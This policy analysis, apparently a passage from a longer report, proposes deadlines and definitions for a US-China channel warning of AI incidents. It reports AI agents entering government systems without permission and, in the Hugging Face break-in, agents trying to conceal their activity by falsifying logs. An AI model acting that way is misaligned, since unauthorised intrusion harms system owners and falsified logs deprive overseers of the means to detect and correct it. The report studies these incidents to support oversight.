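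OpenAI could have completed the first line and most of the form's model section on the day it discovered the entry, and the rest could have waited. A warning system should therefore ask for a few facts immediately and the full form later.

#### When a warning would have been due

The OECD's framework provides a format for reports but sets no deadline for warning another government. For comparison, California requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's limit, from January 2027, is 72 hours.

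If OpenAI had discovered the entry on the day it happened, a 24-hour rule would have required a warning by 19 June, a 72-hour rule by 21 June and a 15-day rule by 3 July. Even a warning sent on 3 July would have reached Canberra 69 days before the actual notice. But these periods start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI found the entry only in early September, it reported within days and the problem was its monitoring.

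California's law might not have applied, since it counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. It also requires companies to report to the state, not to foreign governments. Triolo thought both countries would first need domestic rules that made large AI companies report serious incidents, and Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has also called for mandatory reporting. Without such rules, an American official might learn of an incident from the newspapers and have no information to send to China.

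China sets shorter reporting deadlines for victims of an intrusion. Since November 2025, network operators there have had to report the more serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. Chinese authorities could therefore learn of an intrusion long before an American company had to tell anyone that its AI agent was responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would then assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

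The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that a developer can be slow to discover that its own AI agents caused an incident. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. According to VOA, the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

A channel used only for warnings would have carried nothing that whole week. A government that finds an intrusion should also be able to use the channel to ask whether a company in the other country is running agents that might have caused it. "We don't know yet, but we are checking" would be a useful answer.

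A workable rule for the bilateral channel would require each government to warn the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from its territory has entered a government or critical system in the other country without permission. The warning would not require proof of harm. The full report in the OECD's format could follow within 15 days.

### Borrowing definitions or writing new ones

The strongest reason to borrow the OECD's definitions is that they already exist. The two governments have not publicly defined any terms since September, and negotiators who start from nothing could spend a year defining "incident". Using the OECD's definitions would also benefit other countries. If an AI agent entered systems in both Australia and China, an American official could send Canberra and Beijing much the same report.

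New definitions would fit the purpose better. A bilateral text could cover intrusions that cause no harm, leave out minor privacy breaches and separate accidents from deliberate attacks. Each government would also find it harder to disown a text it had helped write. But each might write the definition around its own complaints. American officials might want to include theft of model weights, while Chinese officials might want to include political content that an American chatbot spreads in China. The United States should refuse to include such content, because the channel would otherwise become a place to complain about speech.

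Beijing accepted the G20 principles, which suggests it would probably object more to an OECD label than to the contents. The clause on human rights would also be a problem in a channel about accidents, because a Chinese official might see it as an invitation to report the state's own use of AI.

The United States is also wary of international bodies, though a bilateral text would give the OECD no authority over either country. The best course is therefore to copy the useful OECD material without the OECD label. Negotiators could put the definition of a hazard, and the parts of the form that deal with the model, the task and the harm, in a short bilateral annex. They could replace the clause on human rights with one on the exposure of personal data, which both countries' laws already restrict. They would then add their own trigger for unauthorised entry and their own deadline for warnings.

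Gong wants the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones they must report. That would be a good agenda for the next round. They could test a draft on the Australian case, which embarrasses the United States, and on a comparable Chinese one. If Chinese officials reject the wording copied from the OECD even when its name is removed, they object to the substance. If they accept the wording but insist that it came from the UN or from China's own AI organisation, the Americans lose little by letting them say so.

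### How the channel could fail

**False alarms.** AI agents often behave oddly, and if one government reported every fault, the other would soon stop reading its warnings. The governments should therefore record the result of each warning, such as a confirmed incident, an ordinary software fault or no explanation. If most warnings in the first year are ordinary faults, the threshold for sending them is too low. But a year without false alarms would also be a bad sign, because it would suggest that officials were waiting for certainty before sending a warning.

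The clearest evidence of silence would be an incident that a victim or journalist made public after the responsible government had known about it and sent no warning. The dates in the form would show whether the government had known, if domestic law required the company to report. The OECD's monitor could help outsiders look for gaps, but it depends on news coverage and will miss incidents that Chinese media do not report.

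Even with a line in place, one government may not answer the other. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test messages would show whether each side is still answering. The most informative test would come just after the trade truce is due to expire in January, because an unanswered message then would suggest that the governments had made the channel part of their trade bargaining.

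Either government could use the other's warnings for propaganda or to assign legal blame. Bessent has said that AI attacks come mainly from Chinese models, and Chinese state media would have good reason to publicise an American company's admission that it had lost control of an agent. Once either government quotes a private warning at a press conference, the other's lawyers will advise sending fewer. The two sides should agree that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will publish it without the other's consent. Each can still announce incidents it discovers itself.

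A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. One such claim would be hard to disprove, but several "accidents" that all reached defence contractors or telecommunications networks would not look like chance, and the receiving government should ask for the agent's original instructions. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information, so the sender may have good reasons to refuse. A trusted technical body in a third country could read the instructions and report only whether they matched the sender's explanation.
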